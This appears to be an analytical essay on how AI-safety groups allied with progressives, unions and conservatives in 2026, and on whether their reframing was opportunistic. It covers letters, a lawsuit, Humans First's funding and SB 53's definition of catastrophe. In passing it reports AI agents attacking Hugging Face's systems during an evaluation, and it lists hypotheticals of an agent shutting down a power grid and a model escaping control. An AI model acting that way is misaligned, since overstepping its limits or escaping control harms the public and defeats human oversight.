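| AI safety groups | The Alliance for Secure AI | Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and others |

The September signatories did not mention jobs, bias or deepfakes. They said whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots deserved attention, but left both out of the minimum they would accept. Leaving out the chatbot rules was a real concession for Common Sense Media, which signed both letters and whose main cause is children's safety. The safety groups endorsed the June signatories' central demand, that states should keep the right to pass stricter laws.

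### Why the wording changed

By September 2026, safety groups and their allies had been presenting frontier rules as Big Tech accountability for two years. The letter that progressive organisations signed, however, opened with extinction and used corporate misconduct to support that concern. If the accountability pitch had won them over, one would expect a letter about misconduct that left extinction out. The signatories gave their reason in the second paragraph, where they cited the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and several whistleblowers' accounts, and wrote that the danger "should now be clear".

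The dates support them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and the next day Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, publicly backed his warning. The letter was ready a week later. Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that this was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". But laboratory employees had been writing open letters since 2024, and in 2026 they could also point to an actual break-in.

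The letters differ partly because different groups wrote and signed them. The June letter had to suit more than 130 groups, from songwriters to environmentalists, and some of them would probably have refused to sign a statement about extinction. The September letter had to suit only 20, about half of which were already committed to AI safety or closely allied with groups that were. The best evidence of a change of mind is therefore the eight organisations that signed both, though one of them, the Alliance for Secure AI, needed little persuading.

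The earlier campaigns probably helped indirectly, because people who had already worked together could agree on a text quickly once events gave them a reason to. The California affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, one of the eight, had co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 with safety groups, and several of the others had fought preemption alongside those groups.

A few progressives had accepted the catastrophe argument before the summer. In April, The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) called for legislation that would let the government shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis began. The op-ed objected that Californian companies had 15 days to report a catastrophe to officials who had no power to act. It combined the catastrophe argument with one about corporate interests, stating that "OpenAI does not want what the average American wants".

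### Public Citizen goes to court

Public Citizen changed more than most. In August, its response to a joint warning from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, accused them of fighting to weaken or block safeguards. Three months later, Public Citizen went to court and used the companies' warnings against them.

On 12 November Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the children's safety group Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the five companies from developing or releasing new models. They wrote in the complaint that no other industry may treat unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’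 AI*).

Their lawyer, the former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, said that it is illegal to release a product the maker knows to be unsafe. The plaintiffs can therefore believe the executives' warnings without trusting the executives, because if the warnings are sincere, the companies are knowingly endangering the public. The plaintiffs also kept their separate concerns. Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable spoke about "a handful of billionaire Big Tech CEOs", and Brooke Istook of Heat Initiative spoke about chatbots that had pushed children towards suicide.

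A lawsuit takes far more work than a signature, and the plaintiffs in this one want much more than SB 53 or even SB 1047 would have required. According to Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*, they are relying on a California law against unfair competition, and say the danger has forced them to divert staff and money from other work. The suit may not get far, because a judge would have to accept that this injury, together with a catastrophe that hasn't happened, justifies halting an industry.

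### A declaration and a march

Safety groups had also tried to build broader alliances. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute promoted in spring 2026, drew support from labour unions and a conservative think tank. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

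They at least endorsed the same headings, such as "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". A union could support the first because it wants a human manager to decide who gets fired, while the institute could take it to mean a ban on superintelligence. The newspaper noted that the new allies didn't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, but some of them continued to take part. On 15 September, Sanders and Bannon both spoke at a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where they attacked technology "oligarchs" and called for urgent laws to slow AI down, according to the Hindustan Times article *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*.

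On 28 February 2026, British activists from PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms, marched together past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. About 300 people came, roughly half from each group, and PauseAI's organisers thought the march was a great success. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction and joined the march, disagreed. He called most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and the mood "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", in remarks quoted by Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. He also felt that the other side wasn't really cooperating with his.

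In 2023, ethics researchers objected when safety advocates cited their work to support an argument the researchers rejected. Hazelden is only one participant, but he had the reverse complaint. He felt that the left was using his presence to support a general campaign against technology companies.

American elections have tested the alliance too. Safety advocates supported Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. They also favoured Scott Wiener for Congress in San Francisco, where his rivals included Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Sanders's supporters and the safety groups could agree on a declaration and still spend money or time trying to defeat each other's candidates.

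### Bernie Sanders and the data centres

Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, has done more than any other progressive politician to link the two sets of worries. At a press conference on 25 March 2026, he said that AI would affect the economy, democracy, privacy and people's emotional well-being, "and even our very survival as human beings on this planet". Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher who used to work at Anthropic, appeared with him in a popular video about superhuman AI. In another video, Sanders mostly let AI executives describe the dangers in their own words.

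In his account, a few billionaires stand to gain from replacing workers, and the same people admit that they may lose control of what they are building. Someone who cares only about jobs and someone who cares only about extinction can therefore support the same politician.

His bill with Ocasio-Cortez would ban the construction of data centres until Congress passes "comprehensive AI legislation". The ban would put pressure on Congress, because companies that need more computing power would want it to pass a law. It could also slow the training of larger models, which matters to people worried about catastrophe. But companies could go on training models in the data centres they already have. And if Congress accepted a law on layoffs and electricity bills as comprehensive, the ban might end without any new duty to test frontier models.

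In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a more direct measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), from Malone News, a newsletter hostile to the campaign, dates their announcement to 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have prompted it. By December, Sanders was calling AI a national emergency and telling the Senate it was "insane" to keep building something that many experts say nobody can control, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

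Data-centre campaigners could give the safety movement the large turnout it lacks. The protest outside Anthropic's office in March drew about 200 people and was the largest AI safety protest in American history. In September 2025, hundreds came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to oppose a single data centre. More than a hundred of them spoke, and the meeting lasted until after two in the morning.

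Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell brought up water. Understanding AI calls this worry greatly exaggerated, because data centres use little water compared with factories or farms, and some safety advocates agree. Those advocates can either keep quiet while their allies repeat a claim they think is wrong, or correct it and annoy the people they hope to recruit. The two groups can agree more easily about electricity, since data centres use a lot of it and utilities sometimes pass the cost of new equipment on to every customer.

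The two movements also want different things. Local campaigners succeed if a company moves its project to the next county or another country, but that does almost nothing for people who fear superintelligence. Many local campaigners may stop once the project is gone. Some opponents of AI also dismiss talk of extinction as advertising for the industry.

### The holdouts

AI Now Institute, whose Sarah Myers West had complained that the existential-risk story crowded out other concerns, signed the June letter. So did Data & Society, which also studies the social effects of technology, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. All three were willing to list biological weapons among AI's dangers. None of them signed the September letter, though the organisers may never have asked them to. These critics had not publicly accepted the claim about existential risk in either letter.

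The same is true of the unions, which had helped with SB 53. They had little reason to sign a letter about frontier models that didn't mention work.

The progressive magazine The American Prospect published the sharpest objection the day before the September letter. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) said that Coxon's warning had caused "mass panic", which they considered the worst setting for making policy. They asked why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. They also suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast, and they distrusted Dario Amodei's proposal to let the biggest companies coordinate their pace.

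Wimbish and Dayen describe a serious danger. Laboratories that slowed down together could save money without losing ground to one another, just as they could under a pause imposed by law. An agreement among competitors to hold back would normally risk breaking antitrust law, but a frightened Congress might exempt them. A movement that had spent years warning about Big Tech would then have helped the largest companies form a cartel. Wimbish and Dayen saw signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a body to write their own standards.

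The September signatories could answer part of this, because they wanted the government to set the standards and asked for audits that the companies could not control. A slowdown can also help a company's finances and still reduce the danger. A shortage of money at Anthropic wouldn't explain why Coxon resigned.

Existing law can do more than many safety advocates admit. Breaking into another company's computers is already a crime, and Public Citizen's lawsuit applies an old kind of claim to AI. But criminal law and damages mostly apply after the harm, and they don't make a company test a model before using it. Even the newest laws have gaps. According to Hindustan Times, SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack because it happened during an evaluation designed to bring out bad behaviour.

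Other left-wing critics have long doubted that the technology is as powerful as its makers claim. The New Republic's *Democrats Are Embracing AI for the Dumbest Possible Reason*, published before the 2026 incidents, accused the companies of building an "aura of inevitability" around general intelligence and asked why such an important industry was so bad at making money. The industry may still prove a poor investment, but that would not change the fact that Hugging Face's systems were broken into.

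### The risk of becoming a Democratic cause

Alliances with the left are politically damaging if Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, as some had by September. RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026) quoted John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, as saying Democrats were "trying to politicize this". President Trump called the risks a "hoax" and people who wanted a slowdown "treasonists". The day after the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona posted that a pause and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democratic agenda. Twitchy's *Democrat Promise* (2026) gleefully collected replies from conservatives who said China would be grateful.

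Anton Leicht had warned about a related danger in 2025. He argued that the influence of the "tech right", the investors and officials around Trump who favoured light regulation, depended on few voters caring about AI. If safety campaigners helped make AI a popular grievance, they might drive the tech right out, but populists with a poor grasp of the technology would replace it. Leicht thought this could push frontier development into secrecy. He also thought the populists' support for safety rules was "incidental", so it might vanish once they held power. He valued the split among Republicans because outsiders could work with one camp to block the other.

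He had right-wing populists in mind, but the point about incidental support also applies to the left. A senator who backs frontier rules because voters are angry about layoffs may lose interest in them if employment recovers.

The usual reply is that AI had already become political, and Leicht himself conceded that this was happening "very quickly". The journalist Jasmine Sun observed in *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) that by the spring of 2026, unions, environmentalists and social conservatives were all hurrying to write AI plans. She expected most people who fought over AI from then on to care about how it affected their existing causes. She also thought safety advocates had helped isolate themselves. When she told some of them in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effects on work, they brushed her off.

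Based on Sun's account, safety groups probably could not have kept the subject among experts by avoiding Sanders, but they could still choose how closely to tie themselves to one party. The September letter included the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative organisation, though most of the other outside allies leaned left or worked on consumer and democracy issues.

Much of the Republican resistance would exist even if safety groups had no progressive allies. In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass a bill requiring a kill switch for rogue AI. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it because he thought it was crazy to regulate an entire industry in a day. Kennedy said there was "no appetite" for regulation among his colleagues. But Ted Cruz called the danger "scary stuff", and by December some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI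 development. Republicans were divided both before and after safety groups shared a stage with Sanders.

### What the allies expect in return

Above all, progressive groups asked the safety movement not to trade away state AI laws. Encode had already joined Common Sense Media, the children's group Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance in leading a coalition against preemption, according to Common Sense Media. In a letter that Transparency International U.S. (2025) published in December, whistleblower advocates strongly supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but refused to accept it in exchange for preemption. They reasoned that employees report violations of laws, so a deal that eliminated the state laws would leave employees with less to report.

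That position rules out the deal Leicht wanted, in which safety groups would accept preemption in return for federal rules on frontier models. The groups give up little by refusing while the federal offer is weak. But if Congress ever offered strict testing and audits in exchange for preemption, a group worried mainly about extinction might want to accept, and its allies would see that as a betrayal.

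In early December, lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, the Associated Press reported. The privacy group EPIC, which had contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, argued that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

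A bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who also co-founded Public First Action, told Hindustan Times that supporters of regulation might have to compromise on how easily the government could shut down a model. They might also have to decide whether a bill should cover only existential risks or also include liability and children's chatbots. Limiting it to existential risks would be easy for someone who cares only about catastrophe, but much harder to explain to Common Sense Media or to the parents who helped save the state laws.

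## Was the reframing opportunistic?

A federal bill that covered only existential risks would force safety groups to choose between their own cause and their allies' causes. Many of their critics expect them to choose their own. These critics regard the groups' talk of children, jobs and Big Tech as opportunistic, meaning that the groups chose those arguments for their effect on an audience and either don't believe them or won't act on them. Progressives, people close to the AI industry and some members of the safety movement have all made similar accusations, but they object to different things.

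### Borrowed victims

Progressive critics say that safety groups use the victims of present harms to pass laws that do little for them. Most have made only part of this charge. The ethics researchers cited in the pause letter and Sarah Myers West complained that talk of future dangers drew attention away from present harms, and House Democrats criticized SB 1047 for "largely ignoring" those harms. In the worst case these critics fear, legislators would hear from a mother whose child died after talking to a chatbot, then pass a law about biological weapons.

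The usual reply is that people can have several reasons for wanting the same law. Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about catastrophe don't make readers less worried about bias, which suggests that the two concerns can coexist. Some progressives who started with concerns like bias have also come to take catastrophe seriously. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future distrusts the companies' warnings but still thinks the danger is real.

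This reply is true of people in general, but it can't tell anyone whether a particular group means what it says.

### Humans First

Critics close to the industry focus more on money. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, argues that organisations tied to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. Critics also allege that the rules would favour Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Anthropic's early investors included two of the safety movement's most influential donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Anthropic said that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

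These critics' favourite example is Humans First, the group behind the May 2026 letter asking Trump for safety tests. It is an unusually clear case of reframing because its founders planned to make the same argument separately to the left and the right.

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January 2026. Joe Allen, who had covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, said that he and the center's leaders had been discussing the idea since the previous summer. Alex McCoy led the left-wing coalition, and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led the conservative one.

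In March, about 75 people came to a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church. The three organisers who spoke all had backgrounds in left-wing organising, Spitfire News reported, while Allen sat silently in a back corner. Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks shared an essay about the group online and called it "a censorship power play". His post got more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

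Jordan Schachtel argued in The Dossier's essay *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that conservatives distrusted effective altruists, who therefore needed "a vehicle that didn’t look like it came from them". In April, Humans First became an openly conservative organisation with Kremer as its chair, and said that its progressive staff would set up their own group. The Dossier took this as proof that the same donors would now have two fronts instead of one.

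The change didn't satisfy other conservatives either. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) called the group's conservative label a lie, citing a Fox News review that found an Illinois Green Party chapter among the organisers of one of the group's protests. Chris Barron, the group's spokesman, responded in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) that converting people had also helped build the MAGA movement.

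Schachtel was right about the origins of Humans First. Jeremy Ornstein, one of its organisers, confirmed to NBC News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and lent it money. Kremer told Transformer that the group hadn't repaid the loan, and she wouldn't say how large it was. Most people would not call an organisation with that history grassroots.

But a front also needs people who repeat someone else's opinions, and the conservatives in Humans First seem to have brought their own. Allen has long objected to transhumanism, the belief that technology can overcome human limits, and he told NBC News that nobody had "head-hunted and stooged" him. Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that stories about chatbots manipulating children had drawn her in. At a New Jersey protest, Transformer found more than 30 people opposing a local data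 centre in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Those it spoke to knew little about Humans First except its name.

The claim that the group serves Anthropic is weaker still. In its main campaign that spring, the group asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, and Spitfire News reported that Anthropic was one of them. The censorship charge also has little support, since Schachtel doesn't identify a Humans First proposal to restrict speech in his essay. He also has a stake in the argument. According to Transformer, he is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which is part of a campaign that supports Trump's plan to speed up AI development.

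### Different words for each audience

Kremer explained the split by saying that the left and the right "operate in completely different ways" and even use different vocabularies. The letter to Trump, for example, warned against "allowing unelected elites to experiment on the public without safeguards or accountability", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two years earlier, Accountable Tech had told Californians that the industry was treating them as "unconsenting guinea pigs". Both groups said that powerful people were testing a dangerous product on everyone else, and they disagreed mainly about which powerful people to resent.

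Political coalitions usually bring together groups that agree on a policy but not on everything else. A union and a church can both support a higher minimum wage without agreeing about God. The unions and left-wing groups that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, including the AFL-CIO's technology institute and Progressive Democrats of America, did so publicly. Their logos appear beside those of ControlAI and Pause AI, so they presumably knew who else had endorsed it.

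Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the declaration after months of conversations with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. She told The Verge that her union and the institute had "been on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". The organisers kept the list of people at the drafting meeting private, so outsiders can't tell who else helped shape the text.

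### Soares's case for candour

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has almost the opposite complaint. He thinks safety advocates should talk about extinction much more, and that avoiding the subject is both weak and a bad strategy. In MIRI's 2025 *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he called many of them "far too cowardly". He was criticising what they chose to say, and acknowledged that an arrogant tone can put people off.

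Soares described a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares thought the guests had hidden their real concern from someone who already shared it.

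He also thinks listeners notice when a speaker's fear and request don't match. If people believed AI was about to kill everyone, he asked, why would they propose a bill about annual safety reports? He was talking about SB 1047, whose drafters he had advised to be much more explicit about extinction. He argued that Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who had talked about AI regulation as a threat to an ordinary young industry, had failed to understand the danger because nobody had stated it plainly.

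His description understates SB 1047, which would have required much more than reports. Citing Cruz and Vance also does little to explain the bill's defeat, since they are Republicans in Washington and California's Democratic governor vetoed it.

A friend of Soares who had helped draft SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares admitted that each of them could read the veto as support for their own view. A few months later, Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill. That supports the friend's view if the aim is to pass a law. But Soares wanted a law that would prevent extinction, and he could fairly say that SB 53 won't do that.

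Soares's best evidence was the response to his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately wouldn't do so in public, so legislators may be willing to hear about extinction long before they are willing to talk about it publicly. The friend also pointed out that even if bluntness worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

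Soares's case became stronger in the autumn of 2026. thezvi reported that the book had persuaded Representative Greg Casar before that summer's incidents. After Coxon resigned, Soares went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came by to ask questions such as how much time was left. The pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But AI ranked only 22nd among 39 issues, even after a sharp rise.

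Candour seems to work better on legislators than on the public. ControlAI's briefings in Britain also suggest this, while messages about extinction finished last in two tests with ordinary people. Casar has used both approaches. Soares might wish that Casar talked less about AI billionaires and more about extinction, but Casar is hardly hiding the danger, since his bill with Sanders would ban superintelligence.

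### Did they say it before it was useful?

A group that made an argument long before it could win votes probably believes it. Encode was fighting biased court algorithms years before it took up catastrophic risk. Its later change of priorities may disappoint people who care about bias, but Encode did not invent that concern to win support for a frontier AI bill. Economic Security California Action and Accountable Tech, which made the corporate-power argument for SB 1047 most forcefully, also believed that argument already.

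The Future of Life Institute has a more mixed record. Its 2023 pause letter raised concerns about lost jobs and propaganda, so the concern for workers in its 2026 advertisements wasn't entirely new. The letter didn't mention children befriending chatbots. The institute could say that this problem became obvious only later, but the problem's value as a campaign theme also became obvious only later.

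It is harder to judge whether the Center for AI Safety was opportunistic. Jason Hausenloy, who leads its policy work, told Transformer that he didn't want "the elite" to make all the decisions about AI, though he was speaking for himself. People who fear extinction can sincerely believe that, but they may find it harder to defend some of the arguments against data centres. Advocates would clearly be opportunists if they raised the worry about water while thinking it exaggerated, though it would be a smaller fault to keep quiet when an ally raised it.

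Joe Allen told Transformer that he never shared the safety researchers' belief that AI would lead to collective ruin. But he thought their warnings, even if exaggerated, were compelling enough to build a social movement on. He came close to borrowing the argument about catastrophe for its effect.

### What they disclosed

The safety groups have been fairly open about their aims. The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement and its long list of signatories on its website. Its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, says that it wants to minimise AI's "global-scale risks", which is a milder way of describing the same fear. In 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the extinction statement in its analysis of SB 53, so the warning was available to Californian legislators. A voter who sees a 30-second advertisement about teachers and first dates is much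 less likely to know about the warning.

The record on money is worse, and it varies between groups:

- **Center for AI Safety.** Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave it more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer. Moskovitz backs Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, as the publication disclosed.
- **Future of Life Institute.** Future of Life Institute (2026) published the budget of its "Protect What's Human" campaign and named the five states where the advertisements were running.
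- **Public First Action.** The nonprofit said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's $20 million is public knowledge, but nonprofits of this type don't have to name their donors.
- **Humans First.** The size of its loan is secret, and it didn't answer Transformer's question about other funders.

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given the Center for AI Safety money for several years and that Humans First had taken none from him. Both statements may be true, but his earlier grants could still have helped the center pay the employees who set up Humans First. Outsiders can't check this without knowing where the loan came from. According to NBC News, the center wrote on X that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, "the better". This is an odd position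 for an organisation that took more than $10 million from a funder rooted in the movement, although the center may have changed its mind.

Public First Action also has one super PAC for Democrats, called Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, called Defending Our Values. Its opponent, Leading the Future, has affiliates for each party too, so the safety side is no worse on this point. But neither of Public First Action's super PACs has AI in its name, so a voter would have to look up the name to learn who was paying.

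Irreplaceable, one of the plaintiffs in the November lawsuit against the AI companies, raises similar questions on the left. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile article, said the group came out of the Center for AI Safety and shares the strategist Jeremy Ornstein with it. Irreplaceable was recruiting organisers at $2,000 a week for student walkouts in October, and the article found no donors named on the group's public pages. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for "the people" to decide the future of AI instead of "big tech CEOs". Its partners included Public Citizen, National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement.

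Irreplaceable hid its fear of catastrophe only briefly. Three weeks after the walkout, it joined the lawsuit over that danger. Its supporters could find out its goals more easily than its sources of funding.

### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophe

A campaigner can sincerely care about deepfakes and still mislead people by promoting a law that has nothing to do with deepfakes. SB 53 is a good law to check because it defines catastrophic risk precisely. According to the summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and the model must have done one of three things. It must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committed, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion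 or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal activity and falls in share prices.

Applied to the harms that campaigners and legislators have talked about, the definition gives these results:

| Harm | Is it a catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
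|---|---|
| A deepfake that misleads voters before an election | No. Nobody is injured, and the model does none of the listed things. |
| Chatbots that push teenagers towards suicide | No. The deaths come one at a time, and the threshold applies to a single incident. |
| Software that rejects older job applicants | No. Discrimination isn't on the list. |
| Mass layoffs caused by automation | No. Replacing workers isn't on the list either. |
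| A scam that uses a cloned voice | Only if the model acts without meaningful oversight and one incident costs more than $1 billion. |
| An amateur who makes a deadly pathogen with a model's help | Yes, if the help is at expert level and enough people could be hurt. |
| An AI agent that shuts down a power grid by itself | Yes, if the harm passes the threshold. |
| A model that escapes control and kills everyone | Yes. |

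A law with a threshold of 50 deaths already covers extinction, so nobody needed to include it covertly. The present harms that drew in many progressives do not meet that threshold.

In its analysis, the committee described several of those harms, including election deepfakes and bots that pose as people. But it also told legislators which dangers had already caused damage and which were still in dispute, and it clearly explained what the bill required. Even some of its evidence about catastrophe didn't match the law. It cited a 2022 experiment in which a modified drug-design system produced 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours. SB 53 covers only very large, general-purpose models, so it probably doesn't cover a specialised system like that one.

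SB 53's campaigners mostly named harms that the bill addresses. Some claims made in support of SB 1047 were less closely tied to what the bill covered, but they came largely from allies such as Accountable Tech and SAG-AFTRA, while Encode openly conceded that the bill didn't deal with deepfakes.

The promise to hold Big Tech accountable is harder to judge. SB 53 makes published safety frameworks binding, but its maximum penalty is $1 million. That is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large", and a much smaller share of the biggest companies' revenue. The final version also stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Progressives who fought to keep Congress from overriding state laws might have expected their allies to object, though few cities were likely to write such rules.

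### Work without a frontier bill attached

Helping an ally is stronger evidence of sincerity when the helper gets little in return. Encode again has the best record of the groups covered here. It worked on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets deepfake pornography and does nothing to regulate frontier models.

The campaign against federal preemption is less useful as evidence, because safety groups were defending SB 53 as well as state laws on chatbots and discrimination. Humans First's protests against data centres are also less useful, since anyone who wants to slow the training of larger models has their own reason to stop new data centres.

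For the unions, the best test of the safety groups' sincerity would have been SB 7, the bill on automated management that Newsom vetoed shortly after signing SB 53. A safety group that spent money and favours on SB 7 would have gained almost nothing on catastrophic risk, so its help would have been good evidence that it cared about workers. Workers' rights are not one of Encode's three current priorities, so a warehouse worker who wants a human to decide whether she keeps her job could reasonably ask how Encode's work would help her.

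### Emphasis, omission and false statements

Most of what critics call opportunism is a choice of emphasis. A speaker with two reasons starts with the one the audience prefers and gives the other less room. Encode did this in its *AI 2030* platform, which began with deepfakes and ended with rogue systems. Readers who finished it knew what Encode feared and could decide whether the early examples supported the later demands.

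Omission is more serious because the audience doesn't get the chance to decide. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements, as Combs described them, never mentioned superintelligence, although the institute was campaigning to ban it. Leaving out money does more damage than leaving out extinction, because a parent could discover the campaign with a quick search, but no search will turn up the size of the Center for AI Safety's loan to Humans First.

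False statements by the safety groups are much harder to find. Calling Humans First "grassroots" comes closest, given who incorporated it, though the group could now point to real protesters. If Anton Leicht described Americans for Responsible Innovation's advertisements against Lori Trahan fairly, they misled through omission and insinuation rather than false statements.

Some of the clearest errors came from the other side. Logan Dobson of the consulting firm Targeted Victory claimed that protesters in a Humans First photograph were AI-generated, but Transformer found that this was apparently wrong. Leading the Future's network had also made an inaccurate claim about Alex Bores's backers, according to Popular Information. These errors don't excuse the secrecy at Humans First, which Kremer could reduce by publishing the loan agreement and a list of donors.
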